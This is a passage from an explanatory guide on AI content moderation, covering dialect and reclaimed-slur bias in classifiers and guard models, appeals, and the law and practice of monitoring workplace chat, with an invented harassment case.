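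The Oversight Board is more hopeful about language models. After Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI in moderation, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the change could reduce false positives, give users better explanations and spare human reviewers from some of the worst material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which are the difficulties in messages 2 and 9. They asked Meta to publish its test results and called for independent oversight.

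In October 2026 the Oversight Board announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). That gives the Board better information than most critics have, but outsiders can't check its conclusions against the confidential material. The Board asked the public for advice on when such systems should pass cases to people, how appeals should work and how to test the models.

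The EFF and the Board differ most clearly on who should decide appeals. The EFF wants a person to decide them. In its decision on account bans, the Board asks for human review to be prioritized in "edge cases" and welcomes AI that makes reviews more accurate. The DSA requires staff supervision, which could mean anything from reading every complaint to checking a sample.

The main argument against the EFF's position is cost. If a person had spent two minutes on each of the 165 million decisions that users contested in the EU, it would have taken 5.5 million hours over two years. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about 1,600 full-time reviewers across all the platforms. Two minutes may be too short for a difficult case, and the reviewers would be expensive, but companies of that size could afford them. On Kit's server, a moderator could read a handful of appeals a month in less than an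 hour.

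## Dialects, reclaimed words and unequal errors

Some members will need those appeals more than others, because bots misread some ways of speaking more often. Suppose members of a server send 10,000 innocent messages, 2,000 of them in one dialect. If the bot wrongly flags 4% of the messages in that dialect and 2% of the rest, speakers of the dialect write a fifth of the innocent messages but get 80 of the 240 wrongful flags, or a third. The owner would see only an overall false-positive rate of 2.4%. If flags turn into strikes that add up to a ban, the gap in bans would be wider still.

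### How a dialect becomes a sign of harm

The best-studied case is African American English, a rule-governed variety with over 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Its speakers can leave out "is", as in "She at the library studying", or mark the negative twice, as in "I ain't bothering nobody", without being rude.

Unequal errors can start when people label training examples. Suppose 200 messages in a training set contain "finna" (about to), and 20 of them are abusive. Annotators who don't know the dialect misread another 60 as aggressive, so 80 of the 200, or 40%, are labeled offensive. If only 10% of the other messages are labeled offensive, a classifier will learn to treat "finna" as evidence of abuse. It will then score "I'm finna log off" higher than "I'm about to log off", even though nobody wrote a rule against the dialect.

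Training data with accurate labels can cause a similar error. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes earlier research in which Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments in Perspective's training data.

### Two studies from 2019

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced the error from annotators to classifiers. They studied two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned which words were common in US neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller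 collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (about 0.35).

They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. "White-aligned" here means wording typical of white users:

| Classifier's label | False-positive rate, African American English | False-positive rate, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
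| "Abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Ordinary chat would probably produce lower rates, because both collections contained extra tweets with words from a list of hate terms. But the test also missed some mistakes, because it counted the classifier as correct when it labelled a friendly tweet offensive and the annotators had done the same.

The classifiers were also more likely to miss offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English. The one trained on the smaller collection labelled 7.9% of these tweets harmless, compared with 1.1% in African American English. Perspective's scores also varied with dialect. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, but gave "I saw him yesterday", which means the same thing, 6%.

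Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-counting classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. They then tested the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used black-aligned language and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned language. All five classifiers put black-aligned tweets in at least one abusive category more often. The gap was widest for "offensive" language, at 17.3% of black-aligned tweets against 6.5% of white-aligned ones. The crowd workers who labelled that collection had been told to judge the whole tweet rather than particular words, but this didn't prevent the gap. For "harassment", the rates were 3.2% and 2.3%.

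Nobody checked which of those tweets were abusive, so differences in content could explain part of the gap. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared tweets that contained the same offensive word. In most cases the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Sap and colleagues' false-positive rates are better evidence of wrongful flags, although they depend on the annotators' labels.

### Newer models

Some older classifiers are still in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, the single-message classifier from the study of teenagers' chats, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15, respectively, and the classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets at nearly every threshold. Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless, but some surely weren't, so false positives don't account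 for the whole gap. Still, an owner can't expect to remove it by changing a single threshold.

Language models can also pick up the bias through the filters developers use to remove harmful text from training data. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that these filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. A filter biased against African American English leaves the next model with fewer ordinary examples of the dialect to learn from. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

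*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on 17,479 tweets and on versions that an AI model had rewritten in standard English. Each model labeled both versions as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. The rewriting may have altered the meaning of some tweets, and the test measured sentiment rather than harassment. But a model that reads a cheerful message as negative is more likely to misjudge whether friends are joking.

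### The audit of reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the group it targets use to express pride or closeness. Software has trouble with these slurs because the same word can be an insult or a greeting. Twitch's AutoMod, for example, also blocks empowering uses.

Chance and Chang ran the fullest recent test. Their 300 posts contain three slurs, with 100 posts for each: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) and the b-word. They compared nine systems:

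| Type | Systems |
|---|---|
| General language models | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, WildChat |
| Moderation models | OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard |
| Older classifier | Perspective |

For each post, the correct answer was the majority view of annotators from the community concerned. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

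kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators call 60% of posts reclaimed and a system calls 50% reclaimed. By chance, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of posts. If they agree on 60%, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A negative kappa means they agree less often than they would by chance.

Across the three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system scored below zero except Llama, which reached 0.04. Annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

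WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. For these words, a server owner would get about the same result from a keyword list. Its developers built WildGuard mainly to check what people ask chatbots, and it may still do that well.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

The added definitions brought GPT-4o, Gemma, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma closer to the annotators' judgments but made Llama and WildChat perform worse.

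ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when Chance and Chang added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The higher score is misleading, because the model became more lenient without getting better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The added sentence lowered the average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, but for the n-word the two drops were almost the same (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the score fell further for derogatory uses. An owner could get much the same result by raising the threshold, and would miss more real abuse either way.

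The models' explanations weren't much help either. After the change, they repeated words from the definitions whatever the verdict. A moderator who reads that a post lacks "camaraderie" learns what was in the prompt, but not why the model applied it that way.

The prompt for the general models also told them to assume that the author belonged to the group, so the audit can't separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of that assumption.

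### How much the audit proves

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the annotators had made the same assumption about the author from the start, while the models without definitions had to guess.

A bigger problem is that the annotators often disagreed with each other. The posts and labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Agreement across all the questions, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.15 for posts with the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

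The audit asked whether each post's use of a slur was reclaimed, and for the n-word, community members agreed no better than chance (alpha = −0.025). Their majority vote is therefore an unreliable standard, and even an excellent model would struggle to match it. This makes the low kappas for the n-word weak evidence that the systems treat Black users' language worst. WildGuard's result is more robust because it flagged practically everything.

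Perspective in effect scored posts containing the n-word as if outsiders had written them. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and again if the author didn't. They then compared the share who would report it with Perspective's score from 0 to 1. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. No n-word post scored below 0.40.

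The language models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and today's strongest models may do better. But a newer model still can't tell from a single line who wrote it or how the target took it.

### The same words from a different author

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a model has some information about the author. Its dataset, QueerReclaimLex, is based on 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. The researchers replaced the slur in each tweet with others from a list of eight. Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged whether each version would be harmful if written by a member of the group the slur targets, and if written by an outsider.

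They labelled 15.5% of the messages harmful if a member of the group wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. The definition of harm accounts for part of this difference, because most of its criteria applied only to outsiders.

Given only the text, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the messages that annotators considered harmful when written by a group member, but its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 18%. Telling it that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised precision to 31%, while recall was 90%. Llama 2 had the highest precision of any model, at 40%. Mistral, given the same examples, missed most of the harmful messages.

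The models' precision was even lower, at most 19%, when the text itself showed that the author belonged to the group, for example by saying "us". But the published figures imply that no more than about 6% of those messages were harmful, so precision would have been low even with a fairly good model.

The whole test is also harder than ordinary chat, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, had scored as highly toxic. The language models they tested are now several generations old. The collection still shows that identical words can deserve different treatment, and that telling a model the author's group may not be enough to produce that treatment.

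### Flagging too much and protecting too little

A bot can silence the speakers of a language and also fail to protect them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that both errors happen because systems judge the form of a message instead of what it does. "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you" both contain the word "queer", but only the second is an attack. A system that relies on the word will flag the harmless sentence and miss attacks that contain no flagged word.

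Sabadin and Harding helped found Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and Kingston advises it. All three therefore have an interest in persuading people that behaviour matters more than vocabulary. They disclose their ties to the company and tested none of its products.

They tested five open systems in eleven languages: a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The test items were hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies condemning it. These are the results for two of the guard models:

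| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless items flagged | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful items missed | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard: harmless items flagged | 61% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard: hateful items missed | 1% | 16% | 40% |

Both models flag less harmless content in Hindi than in any other language, partly because they recognise so little Hindi, hateful or harmless. An owner who looked only at false positives would therefore wrongly conclude that the models treat Hindi speakers best. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless items than in any other language and missed more hate than in any except Hindi.

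Larger models didn't close the gap. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gives a hateful item a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over nine of the languages, this rate rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers did far better in both languages, so the items weren't impossible to judge. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers.

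The results show that performance varies between languages, but they are weaker evidence that the variation has a shared cause. A model might fail in Arabic because it relies on surface form or because it understands Arabic poorly. Only PolyGuard's false positives and missed hate were concentrated in the same language. The word list and the classifier generally missed more hate in languages where they had fewer false positives. The guard models were also used outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots, and nobody compared them with a system that recognises behaviour.

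If an owner makes the bot more lenient towards a dialect, its speakers get fewer wrongful flags, but they may also get less protection from harassment by each other and by anyone who imitates them. The owner therefore has to check for both wrongful flags and missed harassment after every change.

### Better labels

One remedy is to have people who know the dialect or the reclaimed word label the examples. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Choosing different annotators could therefore reduce both errors.

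But community annotators don't always agree. In the collection that Chance and colleagues built, one woman took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another annotator found it nonsensical, and they labelled its context differently. A server owner who asks the only gay member to rule on a word gets one person's opinion and puts that member in an awkward position. Reading slurs for hours is also unpleasant.

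Several annotators are better than one, and their disagreements are worth keeping in the data. If three out of six would report a message, a majority vote is tied unless a tie-breaking rule decides it. The bot could instead treat the message as uncertain and send it to a moderator.

Telling annotators about the dialect is cheaper. Sap and colleagues tried this with 1,351 tweets, each of which got five ratings in each version of the task. These are the shares of ratings saying that a tweet in African American English could offend someone:

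| What annotators were told | "Yes, it could offend someone" |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% |
| To consider the author's likely race | 30.1% |

About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate, since some of the tweets may really have been offensive. Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new labels either. Even so, a short note on the dialect takes almost no effort, and an owner can give one to moderators before they label messages for calibration.

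### Telling the bot who is speaking

Whether a slur is reclaimed can depend on the speaker, so another remedy is to give the bot information about that person. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. In one part, they could also use the profile biographies of the people who wrote the messages.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes an entry to the Italian and Spanish versions of MULTIPRIDE. Tedeschini and Fasulo used a language model to guess from each tweet and its author's biography whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community. They trained a second model to reproduce those guesses and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. On the development data, the combination had an F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for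 a simpler classifier. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Both classifiers received the biographies, so the experiment shows that guessing the author's affiliation added no measurable benefit, not that the biographies are useless.

That benefit would have to be large to justify the intrusion. A bot that estimates who is gay creates a record that could expose someone who has told nobody, and a wrong guess could also be harmful. Tedeschini and Fasulo raise concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and say on the project's website that nobody should use the system to identify or expose a person's LGBTQ+ identity. A server owner who installed it for moderation would find it hard to follow that rule, because each decision would partly depend on a guess about the person's identity.

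Letting members state their identity would be less intrusive, but harassers can lie. Someone who wants to use a slur could add a rainbow flag to their profile and tell the bot that they belong to the group the slur targets. Checking such claims would mean asking people to prove their sexuality or race, which no moderator should do.

Haq and Saldías gave two open models requests that either stated the user's identity or imitated a dialect. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but rarely refused when the request imitated African American English. The study tested chatbot replies rather than moderation decisions, and the researchers wrote the dialect themselves. Still, the results give an owner reason not to assume that adding "the author is Black" to a prompt will make a bot more accurate.

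Even a true statement of identity doesn't settle whether a message is harassment, because people can harass members of their own group. If Jess greets Nora with the b-word every evening and Nora answers in kind, their exchanges are better evidence that the greeting is friendly than Jess's gender is. If Nora asks her to stop, Jess's gender doesn't make the next use acceptable. The bot can find Nora's replies and her request in the chat without guessing anything about either woman.

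### Different thresholds for different dialects

An owner could also set a higher threshold for messages in a dialect that the bot scores too harshly. This can correct an existing difference in how the bot treats speakers. Suppose that among messages scoring 0.7, 60% of those in standard English are harassment, compared with 30% of those in African American English. If the bot uses one threshold for both, it punishes speakers of African American English on weaker evidence.

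In the example at the start of this section, raising the threshold for the dialect could cut its false-positive rate from 4% to 2%, which would prevent 40 of the 80 wrongful flags. Suppose it also cut recall from 90% to 75%. Out of 10 harassing messages in the dialect, the bot would then miss an average of 2.5 instead of 1. Using the earlier values for a private warning, where a mistake does 1 unit of harm and a correct warning prevents 10, the change would prevent 40 units of harm from wrongful warnings and allow 15 more from missed harassment. Total harm would fall on average, but the targets of the missed messages would be worse off, and many of them may speak the same dialect.

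The method also depends on recognising the dialect, which is difficult in short messages. In the data that Ghimire used, the dialect model gave the single word "Smh" (shaking my head) a 90% probability of being African American English. Many Black Americans don't use the dialect in every setting, and some people who use it aren't Black. A harasser could also adopt a few spellings to qualify for the higher threshold. And the bot would have to estimate something close to race for everyone who writes in the channel.

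For a small server, the simpler option is to reduce the harm the bot's mistakes do to everyone. If a flag only alerts a moderator, speakers of the dialect will still be flagged too often, but they won't lose messages or get strikes unless the moderator confirms the flag. The moderator needs to know the dialect or ask someone who does.

### Rules for one server

The remaining remedy is to let each community decide which words its members may use. A server for queer gamers could allow a word that a general racing server blocks. Chance and Chang recommend involving the communities in writing policy and having human reviewers handle cases that depend on who is speaking.

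A vote isn't a good way to decide this. If nine straight members of Kit's server vote to allow the f-word and one gay member stays silent, the owner learns little about whether he feels welcome. The owner could instead invite private objections to any word on the list, without asking for reasons, and keep a word blocked if even one member seriously objects.

The rule should depend as far as possible on what a moderator can check in the chat:

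> These words are allowed between members who use them with each other. Alert a moderator if someone aims one at a member who has objected, at a newcomer, or at anyone during an argument. Do not guess a member's race, gender or sexuality. If you cannot tell how the word is meant, answer "unclear".

This avoids the definitions of pride and camaraderie that models repeated but did not apply reliably. It might still make a model more lenient toward all messages, as the extra sentence did with ShieldGemma, so the owner should test it on past attacks as well as past greetings.

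The rule works best in a group whose members know each other. In a busy Twitch chat, most people are strangers, so the bot would constantly answer "unclear". A streamer there may reasonably block the harshest slurs for everyone, knowing that this will also block some friendly uses. The streamer can at least avoid issuing strikes for blocked words and tell viewers that the block applies to everyone.

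## Workplace chat

On Twitch, a blocked word only stops a viewer's message from appearing, but a flag at work can start an investigation that ends in someone losing their job. The flagged messages may later be used as evidence in court. US courts were considering such messages long before companies sold bots to find them. In *#MeTooBots and the AI Workplace*, Eisenstadt describes a 1995 discrimination case against Microsoft in which the court gave weight to a manager's sexualised emails, although they were unrelated to the job decision in dispute.

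The harasser may also be the target's manager, which makes ordinary signs of consent less reliable. On Kit's server, a row of laughing faces was good evidence that he was enjoying the joke. An employee who sends the same faces to their manager may just be protecting their job. HSF Kramer's summary of research for Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) lists hierarchical structures among the risk factors for harassment.

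### What the monitoring tools do

Microsoft sells Communication Compliance, a tool that checks Teams messages, emails and conversations with its Copilot assistant. An administrator chooses which classifiers to run and can add keywords. The business conduct classifiers cover discrimination, profanity, threats and targeted harassment. Microsoft has also announced classifiers for hate and violence that use large language models and give each message a severity score.

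The tool sends each flagged message to a reviewer, who can remove it from Teams or notify the sender. It doesn't reply in the channel or act on messages by itself. Employees can also report messages they have received.

By default, the tool replaces the names of senders and recipients with pseudonyms to reduce bias. This probably helps most in a large company, because in a team of five a reviewer may recognise people from what they discuss. Hiding names can also hide that one person manages the other, which a reviewer needs to know. D365Hub's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* describes a feature that uses the company's organisational chart to detect harassment by managers, so the software can at least take rank into account.

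Employers need to check who the reviewers are. Microsoft has separate roles for writing the monitoring rules and reading the flagged messages, but it also offers a role that allows both. For at least one type of policy, the first reviewers are administrators, and Microsoft tells companies to assign suitable people immediately. If a company doesn't, the first person to read about sexual harassment of an employee could be someone who normally does IT support.

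The tool supports 12 languages and has only basic defences against people who replace letters with numbers. Microsoft names the false-positive rate and recall as two of its most important measures, but its overview of the tool gives no figures for either.

Employers that use Slack can buy monitoring from outside companies. One of them, Aware, had collected 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees by 2024, according to The Peak's *AI may be spying on your work chats*. Its customers included Walmart and Starbucks, and its software also estimated how workers were feeling. The product and its settings determine who sees an alert and whether it includes names, so staff have to ask their employer.

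### When a flag becomes knowledge

In the US, an employer's liability for unlawful harassment depends on who did it and what followed. The EEOC sets out these rules:

| Harassment by | The employer is liable |
|---|---|
| A supervisor, leading to dismissal, lost pay or a similar penalty | Automatically |
| A supervisor, creating a hostile workplace without such a penalty | Unless it tried reasonably to prevent and correct the harassment, and the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available |
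| A co-worker, or a customer the employer has control over | If it knew or should have known, and didn't act promptly and appropriately |

In January 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted 2–1 to rescind the detailed guidance on these rules that it had approved in 2024. The underlying statutes and Supreme Court decisions still apply, as the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, pointed out. According to L&E Global's *USA*, the rescinded guidance had treated an employer's adequate efforts to monitor the workplace as one sign of reasonable care.

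Employers face a dilemma because of the "should have known" standard. Eisenstadt explains that if nobody reports a co-worker's harassment, US courts rarely find that the employer should have known about it. The acts usually have to be so serious and frequent that they amount to a campaign. An employer that scans every message has a much weaker claim that it didn't know, even about messages the bot missed.

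Eisenstadt imagines an employee who gets sexual emails in a language the bot wasn't trained on. She tells nobody, partly because she assumes management has seen the emails and doesn't care. Her case would probably fail if the company had no bot, but because it has one, she can argue that the company should have known. Eisenstadt is predicting how courts would rule, based partly on earlier arguments about managers who are Facebook friends with their staff.

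Suppose 1,000 employees send 50,000 messages a day, of which 25 are harassment. A bot with 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2% would flag 15 of the harassing messages and about 100 innocent ones. Reviewing the flagged messages at five minutes each would take more than nine hours a day. If the company didn't review them, it would build up a file of harassment it had never read. The bot would also miss 10 harassing messages a day, and an employee could say the company should have caught them.

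An employer could avoid this by not monitoring at all. In a 2000 case about a female pilot whose colleagues harassed her on an online message board, New Jersey's highest court held that employers have no duty to monitor private communications. They must, however, stop harassment by co-workers once they know or have reason to know about it, as FindLaw's *Employers Potentially Liable for Harassing Postings on Electronic Bulletin Boards Exposure* explains. Not monitoring also carries some risk. Eisenstadt cites a 2005 article's proposal that courts ask why an employer hadn't used readily available technology to prevent digital harassment.

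A middle course is to search messages only after someone complains. In HRD's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, Roxanne Petraeus, who runs a compliance-training company, calls this a really appropriate use of AI. She would almost certainly refuse to let software look for bullies on its own, because an employer can't simply dismiss what it reports. Her business gives her some interest in preferring training to surveillance.

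The arithmetic supports her, though. If 20 of 400 messages between two people are harassment, the same bot would find about 12 of them and wrongly flag about one other. But relying on complaints doesn't help someone who is too frightened to make one. An employer that wants to catch those cases should monitor only as much as its reviewers can read, and should tell staff plainly that the bot misses some harassment and that they still need to report it.

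### Retaliation against someone who never complained

A bot can also expose the target of harassment. In another of Eisenstadt's examples, software flags a supervisor's messages to an employee who never complained about them, and the company moves the supervisor to another department. The employee's name leaks, and her colleagues, who liked him, leave her out of meetings and start calling her a complainer.

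US law may not protect her. Title VII, the main federal law against workplace discrimination, bans retaliation against people who have opposed unlawful conduct or taken part in a formal proceeding about it. She has done neither. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that answering questions in an employer's internal investigation can count as opposition, but it has not extended protection to people who object silently. Eisenstadt thinks a sympathetic court might treat the shunning as part of the original harassment, though that argument would be less certain to succeed.

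In the UK, a complaint about sexual harassment now counts as a protected disclosure, the legal term for whistleblowing, according to Mondaq's *Complaining about sexual harassment amounts to a protected disclosure*. This better protects people who complain, but it may not help someone who only received a message that a bot flagged.

### The new duty in the UK

Since October 30, 2026, UK employers have had to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their staff, rather than just "reasonable steps". The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026) also announced stronger protection against harassment by customers and clients. According to CIPD, the professional body for human resources, the duty to prevent harassment covers only sexual harassment, while employers' new liability for harassment by customers and clients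 also covers harassment related to other protected characteristics, such as race. Breaking the preventive duty can raise an employee's compensation by up to 25%, according to DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act*.

It is not yet clear whether a monitoring bot counts as one of the reasonable steps. The UK government expects regulations defining those steps in 2027 or 2028. Acas' *Sexual harassment*, official advice for employers, says that the duty covers online harassment and that what is reasonable depends on an employer's size and sector. In its example of likely compliance, the employer has a clear policy, mandatory training and staff who know how to handle complaints, but no monitoring software. In its example of likely failure, the employer trains one department and leaves a culture of "banter" elsewhere. A company that bought a bot and changed nothing else might also fail to comply.

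### Limits on watching employees

US courts judge workplace monitoring case by case, looking at whether employees had notice, how much the employer read and whether the monitoring was proportionate. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) cites *City of Ontario v. Quon*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a public employer to review text messages on work pagers. The review had a legitimate work-related purpose, and the employer had policies on monitoring. The case concerned the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government, not private companies. Some states also have their own rules, and HRD reports that Maine now requires employers to tell workers about surveillance tools.

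A bot can also interfere with employees' right to organise. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers in the US when they discuss pay or conditions together, whether or not they have a union. Suppose fourteen warehouse workers spend ten minutes mocking the manager who wrote the new rota. The pile-on counter that would have helped Nora would flag all of them for harassment, yet most of what they wrote may be protected. Punishing them for it or spying on the discussion could be illegal. Workers can lose this protection through serious abuse, so someone who knows the law should read the conversation before the company acts.

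The European Union's AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It therefore doesn't cover a bot that detects anger in typed messages, but a bot that detects anger from someone's voice on a video call could break the law.

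The AI Act also classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. A bot that moderates harassment could well qualify. But an amendment has postponed those duties until December 2, 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

Data-protection law already applies to workplace chat. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for reading messages, and may collect no more than that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. The regulation also restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects, so an employer that let a bot dismiss people by itself would risk breaching it. The UK has kept a similar law but has loosened its rules on automated decisions.

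### Does monitoring reduce harassment?

Aware, quoted by Eisenstadt, stated that AI could automatically identify the 75% of sexual harassment cases that typically go unreported. That can't be right as it stands, because some harassment, such as a hand on someone's back in a lift, leaves no message. Christopher To, a management researcher at Rutgers University, makes a similar point in HRD. Software can follow a manager's messages to many subordinates over several years, which no colleague could do, but it can't detect anything said in person.

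The EHRC's research offers little support for these tools. In *UK Harassment Law Is Changing in Three Months*, Adom and Oyekanmi list seven measures that the research identifies as effective. These include offering at least two ways to report harassment, one of them outside the company, and training bystanders to step in, which has some of the strongest evidence. Automated monitoring of messages isn't on the list. The evidence on prevention in general is also fairly thin. Comcare, an Australian government agency, based its review of measures against workplace sexual harassment on only 14 studies.

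Harassment could also move to channels the bot doesn't monitor. Employers should tell staff about monitoring, and often have to, but a harasser then knows which channels to avoid. Communication Compliance can analyse imported WhatsApp messages, but not messages on a personal phone that the employer can't access. Many suspended Roblox users apparently carried on with another account, so some managers who harass staff probably switch to another app.

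If an AI moderator flags half as many messages as before, harassment may have fallen by half or moved to text messages. Low numbers of complaints may also mean that people are afraid to report, according to the EHRC's research. A company could learn more by introducing the tool in randomly chosen departments first and comparing anonymous staff surveys from those departments with surveys from the rest. The surveys would include questions about what happens in person and on private phones.

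Trust probably also affects the result. Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, told HRD that employees who already trust their employer may accept that monitoring is for their benefit, while those who don't will see it as "Big Brother". If he is right, the tool will be least welcome in the companies with the most harassment to detect.

### One case from first flag to outcome

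In an invented case, Martin manages a team of six at a delivery company, and Ana is one of the six.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Week 1, Monday | In the team channel, Martin tells Ana to wear "that dress" to meet a client. Two colleagues post laughing faces, and so does Ana |
| Week 2, Thursday | He writes that Ana won't need slides, because nobody will be looking at them |
| Week 3, Tuesday, 10:40 p.m. | He privately suggests a drink "so we can talk about your review". Ana replies that she'd rather keep it to work |
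| Week 3, Wednesday, 9 a.m. | He takes her off the client's project |

None of the messages contains a rude word. The bot flags the one from Tuesday night because it has read the earlier remarks and knows from the organisational chart that Martin is Ana's manager. By Wednesday morning, the company has four options:

| Response | How it could help Ana | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning in the team channel | Colleagues see that the remarks are unacceptable | Everyone learns that Ana is involved, and Martin can delete or explain away evidence |
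| Private prompt to Martin | He may stop | He may blame Ana, and the company has done very little about something it knows |
| Confidential offer of help to Ana | She gets a say in what happens | She may feel pressed to complain |
| Report to human resources (HR) | Somebody with power over Martin can act | The case may move faster than she wants, and her name may leak |

A public warning is the worst choice here, although it suited Jess's message on Kit's server. If wrongly accusing a manager in front of the team does 60 units of harm, instead of the 4 assumed earlier for a mistaken public reply, the probability of harassment needed to justify a public warning rises from 0.22 to 0.81. Even a correct warning may leave Ana worse off, in which case no probability would justify posting it.

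A private prompt would have been reasonable in week 1, ideally before Martin posted the remark about the dress. By week 3, he has linked a drink to her performance review and then taken away some of her work, so a polite reminder is no longer enough.

The company should therefore combine the other two. The reviewer saves the messages, has the real names revealed in place of the pseudonyms, and passes the case to an HR investigator who doesn't report to Martin. The EEOC has long advised employers to have someone outside the chain of command take complaints, and it says the accused should have no control over the investigation. If Martin's closest friend runs HR, the company should bring in an outside investigator.

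That afternoon, before anyone speaks to Martin, the investigator phones Ana and says, "We've seen some messages Martin sent you, and I'd like to know how you feel about them. You don't have to make a complaint. We may still have to act, but I'll tell you before we do." The call lets Ana decide how much to say. It may also give her the protection the flag did not. If she tells the investigator the messages were unwelcome, her answer can count as opposition under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision.

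Ana says she wants the remarks to stop and is worried about her review. The same day, HR assigns her review to another manager and asks Martin's boss to find out why Ana lost the project. Nobody moves Ana to another team, because that would look like a punishment.

The investigator interviews Martin the following week, and Martin says he was joking and that the client wanted a smaller team. The investigator finds no mention of this in the client's emails, and two colleagues describe similar remarks in meetings, which the bot didn't monitor. The investigator relies on the company's own copies of the messages because people can fake screenshots. Diamond, an employment lawyer, warns that even convincing digital evidence of harassment may be fabricated, and that the employer still has to investigate.

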